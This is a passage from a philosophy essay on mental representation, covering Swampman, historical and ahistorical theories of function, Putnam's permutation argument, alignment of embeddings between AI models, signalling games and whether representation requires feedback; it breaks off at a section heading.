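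Requiring a history avoids this result, but then Swampman's first thoughts also mean nothing. Demski could accept that, because Swampman's brain would quickly start adjusting his thoughts to fit his surroundings, whereas the gas would drift apart. If each purpose comes from an earlier process that had one, a historical theory must also explain how the first purpose arose. The structural view allows purposes to arise gradually by chance, but it implies that the gas means something. Demski treats this as a choice between two reasonable definitions.

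We may be able to avoid the choice. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's essay, replied that nothing produces the pattern in the gas for any system to use, whereas Swampman's senses produce signals that his muscles respond to. The pattern also matches arithmetic only because we read "1" and "+" as we do, much as the ant's picture of Churchill depends on people to see a likeness. Under some other code, almost any patch of gas would state a truth. Swampman's behaviour gives us some reason to interpret his states one way rather than another, but nothing about the gas gives us such a reason.

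### Functions without a past

Diacoumis's reply relies on what Swampman's parts do now, which is how some philosophers define functions. On Robert Cummins's account, a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. From its first beat, Swampman's heart would then have the function of pumping blood.

Such accounts struggle to explain malfunction, since a heart too damaged to pump would no longer have the function of pumping. They have the same problem with content. Dogs, and sometimes foxes, trigger the state D. If D's function is whatever it now does, then responding to foxes is not a mistake.

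Some defenders say that a part malfunctions when it does less than is typical for parts of its type. But nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, and it isn't clear which population to compare Swampman with. Bence Nanay proposes instead that a part's function is whatever would help the organism survive and reproduce if the part did it. On this view, a damaged heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help the organism do so.

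Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, asks under what conditions, on Nanay's theory, an action would have to help an animal reproduce. If actual conditions are what matter, an animal in a sheltered breeding programme may be unable to do anything that affects how many young it has. The theory would then imply that it has none of the representations that guide action, although it obviously still acts. The alternative is to consider standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, for example, because it would dissolve in water under standard conditions, which don't include the film. But Hundertmark thinks standard conditions for an animal are those in which its body and surroundings work as designed, and that this kind of design comes from selection. The theory would then depend on history after all.

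Garson argues more broadly in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that all the main theories that claim to avoid history rely on it. Conley (2025) replies that Garson has misinterpreted those theories. Hundertmark's point about standard conditions seems less secure than the rest of the argument, because a doctor may be able to describe a healthy body without mentioning its ancestors. But anyone who relies on such a description still has to say what makes the body healthy.

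### Functions that come from users

AI systems have something that Swampman lacks, namely people who want them to do things. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) uses this to argue that accounts of content in AI don't need *etiological* functions, meaning functions that come from history. The proposal has two steps:

1. An AI system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.
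2. A part of the system has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

The second step doesn't require anyone to understand the part. Roman concrete lasts a long time in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about this, but they wanted concrete that would last, so on this account the minerals had the function of forming the plates. In the same way, part of a neural network could have the function of carrying information about grapefruits even if no engineer knows it is there.

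According to *Doing without etiological functions*, deployment functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation just as selected functions do, and they better fit the aims of researchers who study the insides of AI systems. These researchers mostly want to know why a model succeeds or fails at what people use it for now, which may differ from what training favoured.

That is a good reason to pay attention to use, but the account has two weaknesses. First, if a part's function is the useful contribution it makes, then a part that does nothing useful has no function to fail at, which is Cummins's problem again. Defining the function by what the part usually contributes could fix this, but then the part's past matters, if only its recent past. Second, any content that comes from users' intentions is derived, so a network, like Dennett's vending machine, would represent different things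 for different owners.

### A copied network and a chance-made one

Suppose developers train a network to pick out photographs of dogs, and one of its activations, which we can also call D, is high when a photograph shows a dog. They then copy the network's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to a new computer. Elsewhere, a random number generator happens to produce the same weights. All three networks respond to every photograph in the same way.

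| Theory | D in the copied network | D in the chance-made network |
|---|---|---|
| Selected functions (Millikan, Neander) | Same content as in the original, if training counts as selection | No content until someone trains the network or keeps it for what it does |
| Shea | Same content as in the original | No settled content at first, but it could acquire some through learning and feedback |
| Davidson | Unclear, since the copy has had no dealings of its own with dogs | No content at first |
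| Fodor | Same content as in the original, if that met his conditions | The same, but only after dogs and other things have actually triggered D |
| Present roles (Cummins) | Depends on what D contributes now | The same as in the copy, if it is part of a similar system |
| Structural optimisation (Demski) | Same content as in the original | Same content as in the original |
| Deployment functions | Depends on what people design or use the network for | No content until people use the network |

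Copying matters in the historical theories because it is one way functions are passed on. The copied D gets its function from the original D, much as a child's heart gets its function from ancestral hearts. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson.

In the nearest published case, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagined silicon brain implants that restore patients' ability to form certain beliefs. As Papineau retells it, molecules in the laboratory happen to form a perfect replica of one implant overnight, and a surgeon uses the replica by mistake. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that her "Swampimplant" had the wrong history, because it does everything she wanted. Papineau again replied that we care about what such states do, and that in the actual world selected states are the ones that do it.

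That reply suits the chance-made network, because nobody will ever encounter one. Even for a tiny network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the probability that random bits would match a given set of weights is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸¹⁶. An engineer could more easily generate many random networks and keep whichever was best at finding dogs, but keeping it for that reason would be a kind of selection. The reply that it would soon acquire content by learning works less well for the network than for Swampman, because his brain would start to change at once, while a network with fixed weights would not change however many photographs it processed.

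In practice, the theories are more likely to conflict when people put a trained network to a new use. Suppose biologists find that the dog network also responds to wolves, and use it to count wolves in a forest where there are no dogs. If D's content comes from its training, D still means "dog" and every wolf detection is an error. If the content comes from present use, D represents wolves and the count may be accurate. The conflict might not last. If the biologists keep copying the network because it finds wolves, finding wolves will become a selected function too.

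## Whether a matching structure is enough for reference

Training and present use can give the dog network's state D different contents. A third approach, the *structural view*, uses neither. On this view, a system's states refer to things because relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, D might be more like the network's state for wolves than its state for herring, just as dogs are more like wolves than like herring.

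To look for such a match, we pair each state with one thing. The pairing is a *structural correspondence* if some relation holds between two states exactly when some relation holds between the things paired with them. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the two relations can be quite different. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire in neighbouring places are strongly connected, so connection strength corresponds to closeness in space.

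The view appeals to people who think language models represent the world, because a model that has never seen a colour may still have learned how colours are related. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave language models words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and compared the resulting activations with a standard measure of colour similarity. According to Williams, the match was modest but statistically significant. He adds that few theorists think such a match is enough for representation, because matches are easy to find.

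### Putnam's shuffled names

Putnam's *permutation argument* shows how little a match may settle. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates it with a language of only three words. A language with three names and one relation word works just as well:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ulm" | Ulm | Vienna |
| "Vienna" | Vienna | Budapest |
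| "Budapest" | Budapest | Ulm |
| "*x* is upstream of *y*" | *x* is upstream of *y* | *x* has more inhabitants than *y* |

The Danube flows past Ulm, then Vienna, then Budapest. Vienna has the most inhabitants, then Budapest, then Ulm. On the usual interpretation, "Ulm is upstream of Vienna" is true because the Danube reaches Ulm before Vienna. On the shuffled interpretation, it is true because Vienna has more inhabitants than Budapest. "Budapest is upstream of Ulm" is false on both interpretations, because the Danube reaches Ulm before Budapest and Ulm has fewer inhabitants than Vienna. Each of the language's nine sentences of this form has the same truth value on both interpretations, and so does any sentence that combines them using "not", "and" or "or".

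The argument works even without a familiar relation, such as population, that happens to put the cities in the right order. For any shuffle of the names, we can list the pairs of cities that "is upstream of" must apply to for every sentence to keep its truth value, and then let the phrase apply to exactly those pairs. The same method works for a whole language if we reinterpret all its words together. Tim Button's summary in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives the example of "cat" applying to cherries.

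Putnam argued that metaphysical realists would have to accept that our words are this indeterminate, though he did not accept it himself. His argument is also a problem for the structural view, because it applies to thoughts as well as words. Even if we knew how all of someone's thoughts were related and which were true, we could not tell from this alone whether she was thinking about cats or cherries.

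### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had made a similar argument in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis credits Newman with anticipating Putnam.

Any three things, such as a spoon, the Moon and a piano, have exactly the same structure as the three cities on the river. In logic a relation can be any set of ordered pairs, so some relation holds between the spoon and the Moon, between the Moon and the piano, and between the spoon and the piano, and in no other case. Saying that some things have this structure therefore says little more than that there are three of them. Lewis makes the general point that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, as long as the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things.

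A defender of the structural view must therefore say which relations count. If "is upstream of" has to match the actual relation of being upstream, only one of the six ways of assigning the three names to the three cities makes the sentences true.

Sometimes several assignments fit equally well even when the relation is fixed. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, consider nine hues spaced evenly around a colour wheel. Pairing every hue with the next one preserves all the distances between hues, so we cannot tell from distances alone whether one observer's red matches another's red or some other hue. Adding more evenly spaced hues doesn't help, and searching 64 times as long for the best match didn't either.

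Xu and Kanan showed the colours to 12 vision models and took 93 sets of activations from them. They split each set in half and tried to match the colours across the two halves, so they knew the right answer. With the evenly spaced hues, the match was badly wrong 75 per cent of the time. With nine colours chosen to avoid this symmetry, it was badly wrong only 2 per cent of the time. So structure can single out one match if the things being matched are irregular enough, and most collections of ordinary objects probably are.

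### Ruling out the other matches

Lewis thought that the world itself rules out most of the shuffled interpretations. Silver things are alike in nature, whereas many classes are arbitrary collections. Lewis gives the example of a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to this object, but he calls it a less *eligible* referent than a sparrow. The most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less eligible the longer their definitions in those terms. For Lewis, the correct interpretation best balances making what people say true against giving their words eligible referents.

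Putnam argued that any proposal of this kind just adds more sentences to interpret. If we add a theory of eligible referents, we can reinterpret the word "eligible" along with all the others. Lewis replied that the referents must actually be eligible, and that it is not enough for the sentence "The referents are eligible" to come out true on some interpretation. This seems right, and someone who thinks that reference requires a causal connection can give the same reply.

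Eligibility does not help much with the three cities, since having more inhabitants is about as natural a relation as being upstream. It would help more in a larger language. If the language also had words for being in Austria, having a cathedral and speaking Hungarian, the shuffled interpretation would need a strange substitute for nearly every one of them. Still, Lewis accepted that eligibility might not rule out every rival. He thought undetached rabbit parts were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, defends the view that Lewis never really held this theory, while Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride say they have decisive evidence against that view.

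Causal connections between some of the names and their referents can also exclude rival interpretations. If the right sort of causal connection ties "Vienna" to Vienna, the shuffled interpretation in the table is wrong. But we could still swap the referents of "Ulm" and "Budapest" and let "is upstream of" mean "is downstream of". Tying a second name to its city rules this out too. Even then, "is upstream of" could mean "is west of", because the three cities also run from west to east. Adding the town of Mohács, which is downstream of Budapest but slightly farther west, would distinguish the two meanings.

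A few causal connections and a rich structure can therefore fix reference together, though neither could alone. But any theory of those connections still has to rule out the image of Vienna on someone's retina as the referent of "Vienna". Structure may not help, because the images of things often stand in much the same relations as the things themselves.

Shea's reply is that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this into two requirements:

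1. What the system does next must depend on the relations among its states. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might match all sorts of things, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades.
2. The closeness of the match must help to explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies.

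A rat's place cells may meet both requirements. In several models of how rats plan, the brain uses the connections between these cells to find a short route before the rat sets off. This works only if the connections match the layout of the area.

Shea's requirement gives a better reason than Lewis's for excluding the rivals. It is much easier to see why a frog's brain should be about whatever helps the frog succeed than why it should be about natural kinds just because they are natural. The drawback is that structure no longer determines reference by itself, because what counts as success depends on the system's task functions.

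### The blindfolded traveller

Someone might try to avoid these additions by saying that a set of beliefs is about whatever it fits best. Demski compares this proposal to sliding a semi-transparent map over a landscape until it lines up as well as possible. The features of the map that still don't line up represent false beliefs.

Suppose a blindfolded person in Paris believes she is in London, with the Thames on her left and the Houses of Parliament straight ahead. Her detailed picture of her surroundings is entirely wrong, but it fits a certain spot in London perfectly. If a picture is about whatever it fits best, then hers is a true picture of that spot in London, rather than a false picture of where she is.

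A defender can reply that her surroundings have matched her beliefs about them for years, and that this long record settles how to interpret her present beliefs. Demski doubts that the record must always settle this. The reply also makes the meaning of each belief depend on all the others, so changing one belief could change what another is about. And the long record seems to be the wrong explanation. Her picture is about Paris because she is there, and if she acts on it, she will bump into things in Paris.

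### Aligning text models with each other

None of this shows how good the matches in real networks are. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which predicts that as networks grow and learn from more data, they will come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from text or images.

An *embedding model* turns each text or image into a vector. We cannot directly compare vectors from two models, just as we cannot compare grid references from two maps with different grids, but we can compare the distances between vectors within each model. For example, both models may put "cat" closer to "dog" than to "aeroplane". If the two patterns of distances are similar enough, we should be able to work out which vectors correspond without seeing any matched pairs.

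Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for pairs of text models. They gave their system, vec2vec, a million vectors from each model, with different passages for each. The system learned to translate one model's vectors into the other's so that a second network could not distinguish the translations from the other model's actual vectors. The translations also had to preserve the similarities between texts, and translating a vector into the other model's space and back had to produce roughly the original vector.

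They then tested it on new texts in batches of 8,192. When they translated vectors from a model called Granite to an unrelated one called GTR, the nearest real vector was the correct one for 99 per cent of texts, compared with about 0.01 per cent by chance. The results were much less reliable with medical records and with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. For another pair of text models, reducing one model's share of the training data from a million vectors to 10,000 cut accuracy from 92 per cent to 1 per cent.

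Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, found that vec2vec's average result on ten pairs of text models was close to chance. But their simpler method matched the texts almost perfectly, so the models did share structure.

### Aligning text with images

Images and text are harder to align. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged each model's vectors for a category such as "cat", then looked for the pairing of image categories with text categories that best preserved the distances between categories. Across 33 vision models and 27 language models, this worked for some sets of categories but not others.

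The 2026 method deals with individual images and captions:

1. Sort each model's vectors into 30 clusters.
2. Pair the image clusters with the text clusters so that the similarities within each set match as closely as possible.
3. Use these pairs to guess which caption goes with which image.
4. Rotate one set of vectors to bring the guessed pairs together, guess again, and repeat.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues tested 21 combinations of vision and language models on a large collection of captioned photographs. On average, 15.4 per cent of captions ended up closer to a photograph than its own caption did. Chance would give 50 per cent. The figure for CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, was 0.06 per cent. When the images and captions used to align the models came from different collections, the average was 23.6 per cent.

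The average does not show how often the method fails. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran it 105 times, and in 68 of the runs more than 5 per cent of captions ranked above the right one. They then combined the vision models into one shared space and the language models into another, and aligned the two spaces. With this change, none of the 105 results failed by the same standard, and the average error fell from 14.6 per cent to 1 per cent.

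Researchers still dispute how much detail vision models and language models share. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model. The two models shared 13.5 per cent of these neighbours when there were 1,024 captioned images to choose from, but only 0.8 per cent when there were 15 million. A photograph of a car shows why this might happen. In a small collection, both models may pick the few other cars. In a large one, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that mention the same model of car. Pairs of vision models continued to share neighbours as the collection grew, so the larger number of images alone doesn't explain the drop.

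Gröger, Wen and Brbić came to a different conclusion in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). After they corrected for chance similarities, most of the evidence that the models' overall layouts were converging disappeared, but the models still matched in which items were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that the ten nearest neighbours in a collection of about a thousand items show only broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that agreement weakens when the distances themselves must match.

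Better language models may still align more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend had levelled off in recent models, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. Even then, vision and language models align much less closely with each other than models of the same kind do.

### Why the best match need not be reference

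These results answer part of Newman's objection. He allowed any set of pairs to count as a relation, but training fixed the distances in each model before anyone compared them. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair 20 image categories with 20 text categories. If the pairing that best preserves the distances is also the one people would call correct, that is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

But the best match can be wrong. Yin and colleagues also tried to align medical scans with their captions, and molecules with their descriptions. Their unpaired method did no better than chance, though a method that used the true pairs did much better. The unpaired method scored its own wrong answers higher than the answers based on the true pairs, so a longer search for the highest score would not have helped. A caption belongs to a scan because someone wrote it about that scan, even if another pairing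 fits the distances better.

The match is also between two models, not between a model and the world. Like resemblance, it is symmetrical, whereas reference is not. If cats cause the vision model's state in a way that makes the state refer to them, the match might give us a reason to connect the language model's vector with cats too. But that connection would depend partly on causation.

A system might be able to refer to many things by having causal connections to a few of them and a good structure for the rest. A finding by Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues fits this idea. Their method used no known pairs of images and captions, while rival methods needed between 100 and 500 pairs to do as well, except for one that never did.

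The match has another possible explanation. Williams points out that patterns in how people use words may mirror relations among things. A language model's vectors could then match the world simply because they match the text. The model does not use the researchers' maps between text and images, and it would produce the same sentences if nobody had made them. But it may well use the relations among its own vectors to choose its next word. To show that it exploits a match with cats, and not just with sentences about cats, we would have to show that the match with cats helps to explain its success.

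## Whether representation requires feedback from the environment

A match with the world can explain a system's success only if success makes some difference to the system. When a rat's map of its surroundings leads it to food, the rat eats, survives and repeats what worked. Perhaps what turns a mere match into representation is this kind of feedback, in which the effects of an action return to whatever produced it. The idea that representation requires feedback could mean at least four things:

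- The *history claim* is that feedback must have helped to build the state at some point, through evolution, learning or training.
- The *learning claim* is that the individual itself must have learned from feedback.
- The *detection claim* is that the system must be able to discover at least some of its own errors.
- The *live claim* is that the thing the state is about must be able to correct the system now, through some causal route.

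A frog that snaps at flies without having learned to meets the condition in the history claim but not the one in the learning claim. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food meets both. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, describe the rat's learning as selection within a single animal, in which its earlier presses are the "ancestors" of the present one. An agent can meet the condition in the live claim without meeting the one in the history claim. Swampman, for example, has no history, but he can see where he is going and correct his steps from his first moment.

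### The argument from error

The most general argument for a feedback requirement starts from the possibility of error:

1. A state has content only if it can be wrong.
2. It can be wrong only if something fixes its target, meaning the thing or condition it is supposed to match.
3. Only a process that responds to mismatches can fix a target.
4. So a state has content only if a process that responds to mismatches has fixed its target.

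Most philosophers accept premise 1, but it supports the detection claim only if an agent that can be wrong must also be able to find out that it is, which doesn't seem to be true. On Putnam's account, an English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 made a mistake that nobody alive could have detected.

Premise 2 doesn't specify when or where the target is fixed. A will determines who inherits a house even though its author can no longer correct misreadings. Similarly, natural selection could determine what a frog's signal is supposed to match before the frog hatches. The argument therefore doesn't support the learning claim. It also doesn't support the live claim, unless targets must be maintained to persist. The history of "Madagascar" shows that people's later dealings with things can change what a name refers to, but not that the name would have lost its reference without them.

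The remaining claim, the history claim, depends on premise 3. Fodor, with asymmetric dependence, and Lewis, with eligible referents, both tried to explain how a target could be fixed without any response to error, so a defender of the premise must show that no such account can work. Even natural selection fits the premise badly, since the vervets' eagle call spread because of the times it was right, and selection hardly responded to the false alarms.

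### How success can create a code

A simple model of communication shows how much success can achieve without any response to error. In 1969 Lewis described a *signalling game*, in which a sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Lewis assumed that the players reason about each other. Brian Skyrms later replaced this reasoning with natural selection or trial and error, as Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) explain in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. The players therefore don't need to understand anything beforehand.

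The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the game with the lanterns of the Old North Church, from the American War of Independence. The British plan a series of invasions, each equally likely to come by land or by sea. The sexton of the church can see which is coming, and the colonists across the river can see only his lanterns. Each round has four steps:

1. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea. He draws a ball from the urn for the route he sees. At the start, each urn contains one ball that shows one lantern and one that shows two.
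2. He hangs that number of lanterns.
3. The colonists have an urn for one lantern and an urn for two, each of which starts with a "land" ball and a "sea" ball. They draw from the urn for the number they see, and prepare for the route on the ball.
4. If they prepared for the right route, both players put their balls back and add another of the same type to the same urn. If not, they just put the balls back.

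At first the colonists are right half the time. Suppose that the first invasion is by land, the sexton happens to hang two lanterns, and the colonists happen to prepare for land. The land urn now holds two two-lantern balls and one one-lantern ball, and the two-lantern urn holds two "land" balls and one "sea" ball. If the next invasion is also by land, the colonists' chance of being right is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61 per cent.

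If it is by sea, their chance has fallen to 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Their overall chance has risen from 50 per cent to just over 51. If they then succeed at sea with one lantern, their chance rises to 5/9, or about 56 per cent, whichever route the British take.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that the proportion of successes approaches 100 per cent with probability 1. The players end up with one of two equally likely codes, in which two lanterns go with either land or sea. This was not obvious, because the players might have kept "babbling", with the sexton ignoring the route and the colonists ignoring the lanterns. When both do this, neither can do better by changing alone.

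The proof shows why they don't get stuck by comparing two products. The first is the number of two-lantern balls in the land urn times the number of one-lantern balls in the sea urn, and the second is the number of one-lantern balls in the land urn times the number of two-lantern balls in the sea urn. Both products start at 1. Once one is larger, further rounds tend to widen the gap between them relative to the total number of balls, so a small accidental lead grows into a code.

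The urns do not change after a failure. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as stated, since a process can produce a code just by strengthening what worked. The process must still treat success and failure differently, so the game fits the history claim once we drop the requirement to respond to mismatches.

Success doesn't always produce a perfect code. With more than two states, or when some states are more common than others, the players sometimes settle on one signal for several states. The signals in this game also have no parts, unlike sentences. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes models that go further, including a group by Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms in which a penalty for each signal helps learners develop signals that each stand for a single aspect of the situation.

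#### Why it is hard to say that a signal is false

Suppose that 96 per cent of two-lantern signals are now sent when the invasion is by land. One night the sexton draws an unlikely ball and hangs two lanterns for an invasion by sea. We would like to call this signal false.

Skyrms measured a signal's content by how much it changes the probability of each state. Two lanterns raise the probability of land from 0.5 to 0.96 and lower that of sea from 0.5 to 0.04. The content is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each state, which is 0.94 for land and −3.64 for sea. Skyrms held that we can put such content into a sentence when the signal reduces the probability of some state to zero. The content is then that the world is in one of the remaining states.

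Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* shows that no signal can be false on this account. A false signal would have to occur in a state that it rules out. But if a signal ever occurs in a state, it doesn't reduce that state's probability to zero, so it doesn't rule that state out. Dretske's disjunction problem arises again with the lanterns, even if the sexton never makes a mistake. The original balls never leave the urns, so after any number of rounds he might still hang two lanterns for either route. Two lanterns therefore mean only "land or sea", which the colonists already knew.

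Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest *separating equilibrium*, a stable situation in which the sender uses a different signal for each state. The sexton's urns are close to the code in which two lanterns go only with land, so the lanterns mean "land" and his signal is false. At the start of the game, however, the two codes are equally near. Birch also accepts that applying the proposal to real animals raises serious difficulties.

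Shea and colleagues instead distinguish *informational content*, which depends only on probabilities, from *functional content*, which depends on which states of the world help to keep the players' behaviour stable. They identify functional content by comparing what each player gains from a signal with what they would gain if the receiver did the best it could without signals. Colonists who ignored the lanterns would be right half the time. If they prepare for a land invasion when they see two lanterns, they do better than that when the invasion is by land and worse when it is by sea. Once the code is stable, two lanterns therefore have the functional content "land", even on a night when the sexton makes a mistake. Signals have no functional content before the players reach a stable arrangement, though they may already carry plenty of information.

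Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, later proposed a new account meant to allow for false signals. Birch had to supplement information with the code the players are approaching, and Shea and colleagues had to supplement it with the successes that keep a code in place. Both proposals also rely on the modeller to say which states matter. In the sexton's game, the rules make success depend on the invasion rather than on the image in his eye. For a real animal, a theory has to explain why the signal is about the distant thing.

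### Learning new signs of the same thing

In 1986, Dretske tried to explain this by appealing to learning. Garson restates the argument in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* using a kangaroo rat. Either the image of a rattlesnake or its rattle can put the rat's brain into a state R, and the rat can learn that a certain smell goes with snakes too. R is not about any one of these signs, because the others also trigger it, and it is not about a fixed list of them, because the rat can keep learning new ones.

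Garson answers the objection that the list is still complete at any given moment by saying that content should follow function. Nothing in the rat has the function of producing R in response to today's list. The rat has a mechanism for producing R in response to whatever signs it learns, so the list isn't R's content even today. Garson thinks Dretske was wrong to suggest that R also had a content that changed over time.

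The answer seems to bring the problem back. "Whatever sign learning has connected with R" describes what reaches the rat's senses, and it stays the same throughout the rat's life. To explain why R is not about that, we could say that connecting new signs with R helped rats only because the signs came with snakes. This seems right, but the explanation now relies on past success rather than on the open-ended list.

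Two other proposals try to explain representation without appealing to learning. One, Schulte's, relies on *constancy mechanisms*, like the one that lets us see that a person walking away is not shrinking. Many different images produce the same state, so he takes the state to be about the person. To rule out the long list of images as the content, he requires the content to be the least disjunctive of the state's normal causes. Garson objects that this requirement is ad hoc. He also argues that constancy mechanisms are only one example of the mechanisms Dretske had already described, which turn many inputs into one state.

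The philosopher Dan Lloyd imagined a simple device called Squint, which Aizawa (1994) discusses in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*. Squint has two light sensors with overlapping fields of view, and it moves forward only when both fire. If each sensor independently misfires 1 per cent of the time, both misfire only once in 10,000 times. Lloyd held that Squint's state represents a light in the area of overlap, the single event most likely to have occurred when both sensors fire. Aizawa objects that Lloyd's conditions for representation are too weak, because things that have no meaning satisfy them.

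Even if Dretske's argument works, it requires less feedback than it seems to. A rat could connect a smell with snakes just because the two occur together, without ever finding out that it had made a mistake. Garson's version depends on a mechanism that evolution gave the rat, so a rat that had not yet learned anything would qualify.

Innate perception is the main counterexample to the claim that representation requires learning. If a young toad can pick out its first worm without having learned to, it is hard to see why its visual state should represent nothing before the toad has practised. Dretske seemed to give up learning as a general requirement, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still held that a state needs learning to have the kind of content that explains behaviour.

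### Errors that a system can find for itself

The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard argues in *Robots and Representations* that something is a representation *for* a system only if it can be true or false for that system. He concludes that the system must be able to detect error. He thinks Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all overlook this more basic requirement. On their theories, an observer with the right information could say that a frog's signal is wrong, but the frog might have no way to tell.

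Bickhard describes how a robot could do this. Its sensors put it into a state that indicates what will happen inside the robot if it makes a certain movement. The indication can consist of two pointers in its memory, one to the routine for the movement and one to a location that should contain a "1" afterwards. The robot moves, the environment responds, and the response affects its sensors. If the location doesn't contain a "1", the indication was false, and the robot can use this to change its behaviour. The pointers refer only to parts of the robot's own program, so he isn't assuming that the robot already represents the world.

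Such indications also help a system to choose. A frog that sees a fly may have an indication that flicking its tongue will lead to eating, while a hawk's shadow produces one about jumping into the water. If the frog sees both, it can compare the expected results. Bickhard extends the account to objects. A child can look at a toy block, chew it, drop it or throw it, and each of these actions leaves the others possible, but burning the block does not. He proposes that, for an infant, the block is no more than this lasting pattern of possibilities.

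The strongest part of Bickhard's case is about learning. A system that cannot register failure has no basis for changing what it does. (The lantern players can register failure, since they learn whether they succeeded, although they change what they do only after a success.) This shows that error detection is useful for learning, but a state that no longer changes might still have content.

The robot detects that one internal state did not follow another, but this could be because there was no fly, its tongue missed, or a sensor failed. If a lead pellet somehow produced the expected state, the frog would have no error to detect. Bickhard could accept that the indication is then true, because on his account it only attributes to the environment whatever would produce the expected result. The content of the frog's state is then much less specific than "fly". He could also say that richer concepts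 grow out of these simple indications. But people can plainly have false beliefs whose falsity they will never discover, so the richer concepts no longer individually meet the original requirement.

### Tracking what is out of reach

Some systems correct for problems that arise between them and a distant thing, which might help to explain why their states are about that thing. When a laptop's battery indicator shows "84%", this is a sign that the display program received the number 84, that the battery's circuitry calculated that number from measurements of current, and that the battery is about 84 per cent charged. We take the reading to be about the charge, even though it is a more reliable sign of the first two, since fewer things can go wrong between them and the screen.

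One proposal is that the displayed percentage is about the battery's charge because the system works to keep the two matched, a process called *reference maintenance*. Suppose the current sensor begins to read 5 per cent too low, and the laptop corrects for this the next time the battery is full. From then on, "84%" corresponds to a different sensor reading but the same charge as before. The correction would make no sense if the indicator's function were to report the sensor reading.

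The laptop's content is derived, because its designers decided what to keep constant. But animals also have mechanisms that compensate for changes in their senses, and nobody designed those. The proposal resembles Schulte's but has the advantage of covering changes over months as well as changes from one glance to the next. It doesn't establish the live claim, because designers can allow for many sources of error in advance, and the laptop's reading is still about the charge between corrections.

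In *On the Origin of Objects*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith went further and argued that representation begins when contact with an object is broken. His example, which Keer (2019) explains in *The middle distance*, is an imaginary "super-sunflower" that grows among redwoods. An ordinary sunflower, as popularly imagined, turns with the sun but stops when the sun goes behind a tree. The super-sunflower keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute. If the sun is hidden for 40 minutes, the flower turns about 10 degrees and faces roughly the right way when the light returns.

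While the sun is in view, its light drives the flower much as heat bends the metal strip in a thermostat, and Smith saw little need to talk about representation. Once the sun is hidden, the flower has to stay coordinated with something that is no longer affecting it. Smith called this coordination "the forerunner of semantics". He didn't think the flower had genuine content, which he believed would require a much richer pattern of losing and regaining contact.

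He made the same point with a computer that stores a string of 32 ones and zeros together with a count of the ones. If the string contains 19 ones, the count should be 19. The count would be useless if it changed at random, but also if it changed automatically whenever the string did, because then it could never reveal that a digit had flipped by accident.

If Smith is right, representation needs nearly the opposite of constant correction by the referent. Suppose someone rotates the super-sunflower's pot while the sun is hidden. The flower now points the wrong way, and the sun can't correct it until the light comes back. Even if clouds then cover the sky for the rest of the day and no correction comes, the flower was still pointing the wrong way. Smith's view may go too far in the other direction, since a person watching a dog in plain sight surely represents it. Representation seems to depend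 on whether the person's state could keep tracking the dog if it ran behind a hedge.

### The dead, the future and colours never seen

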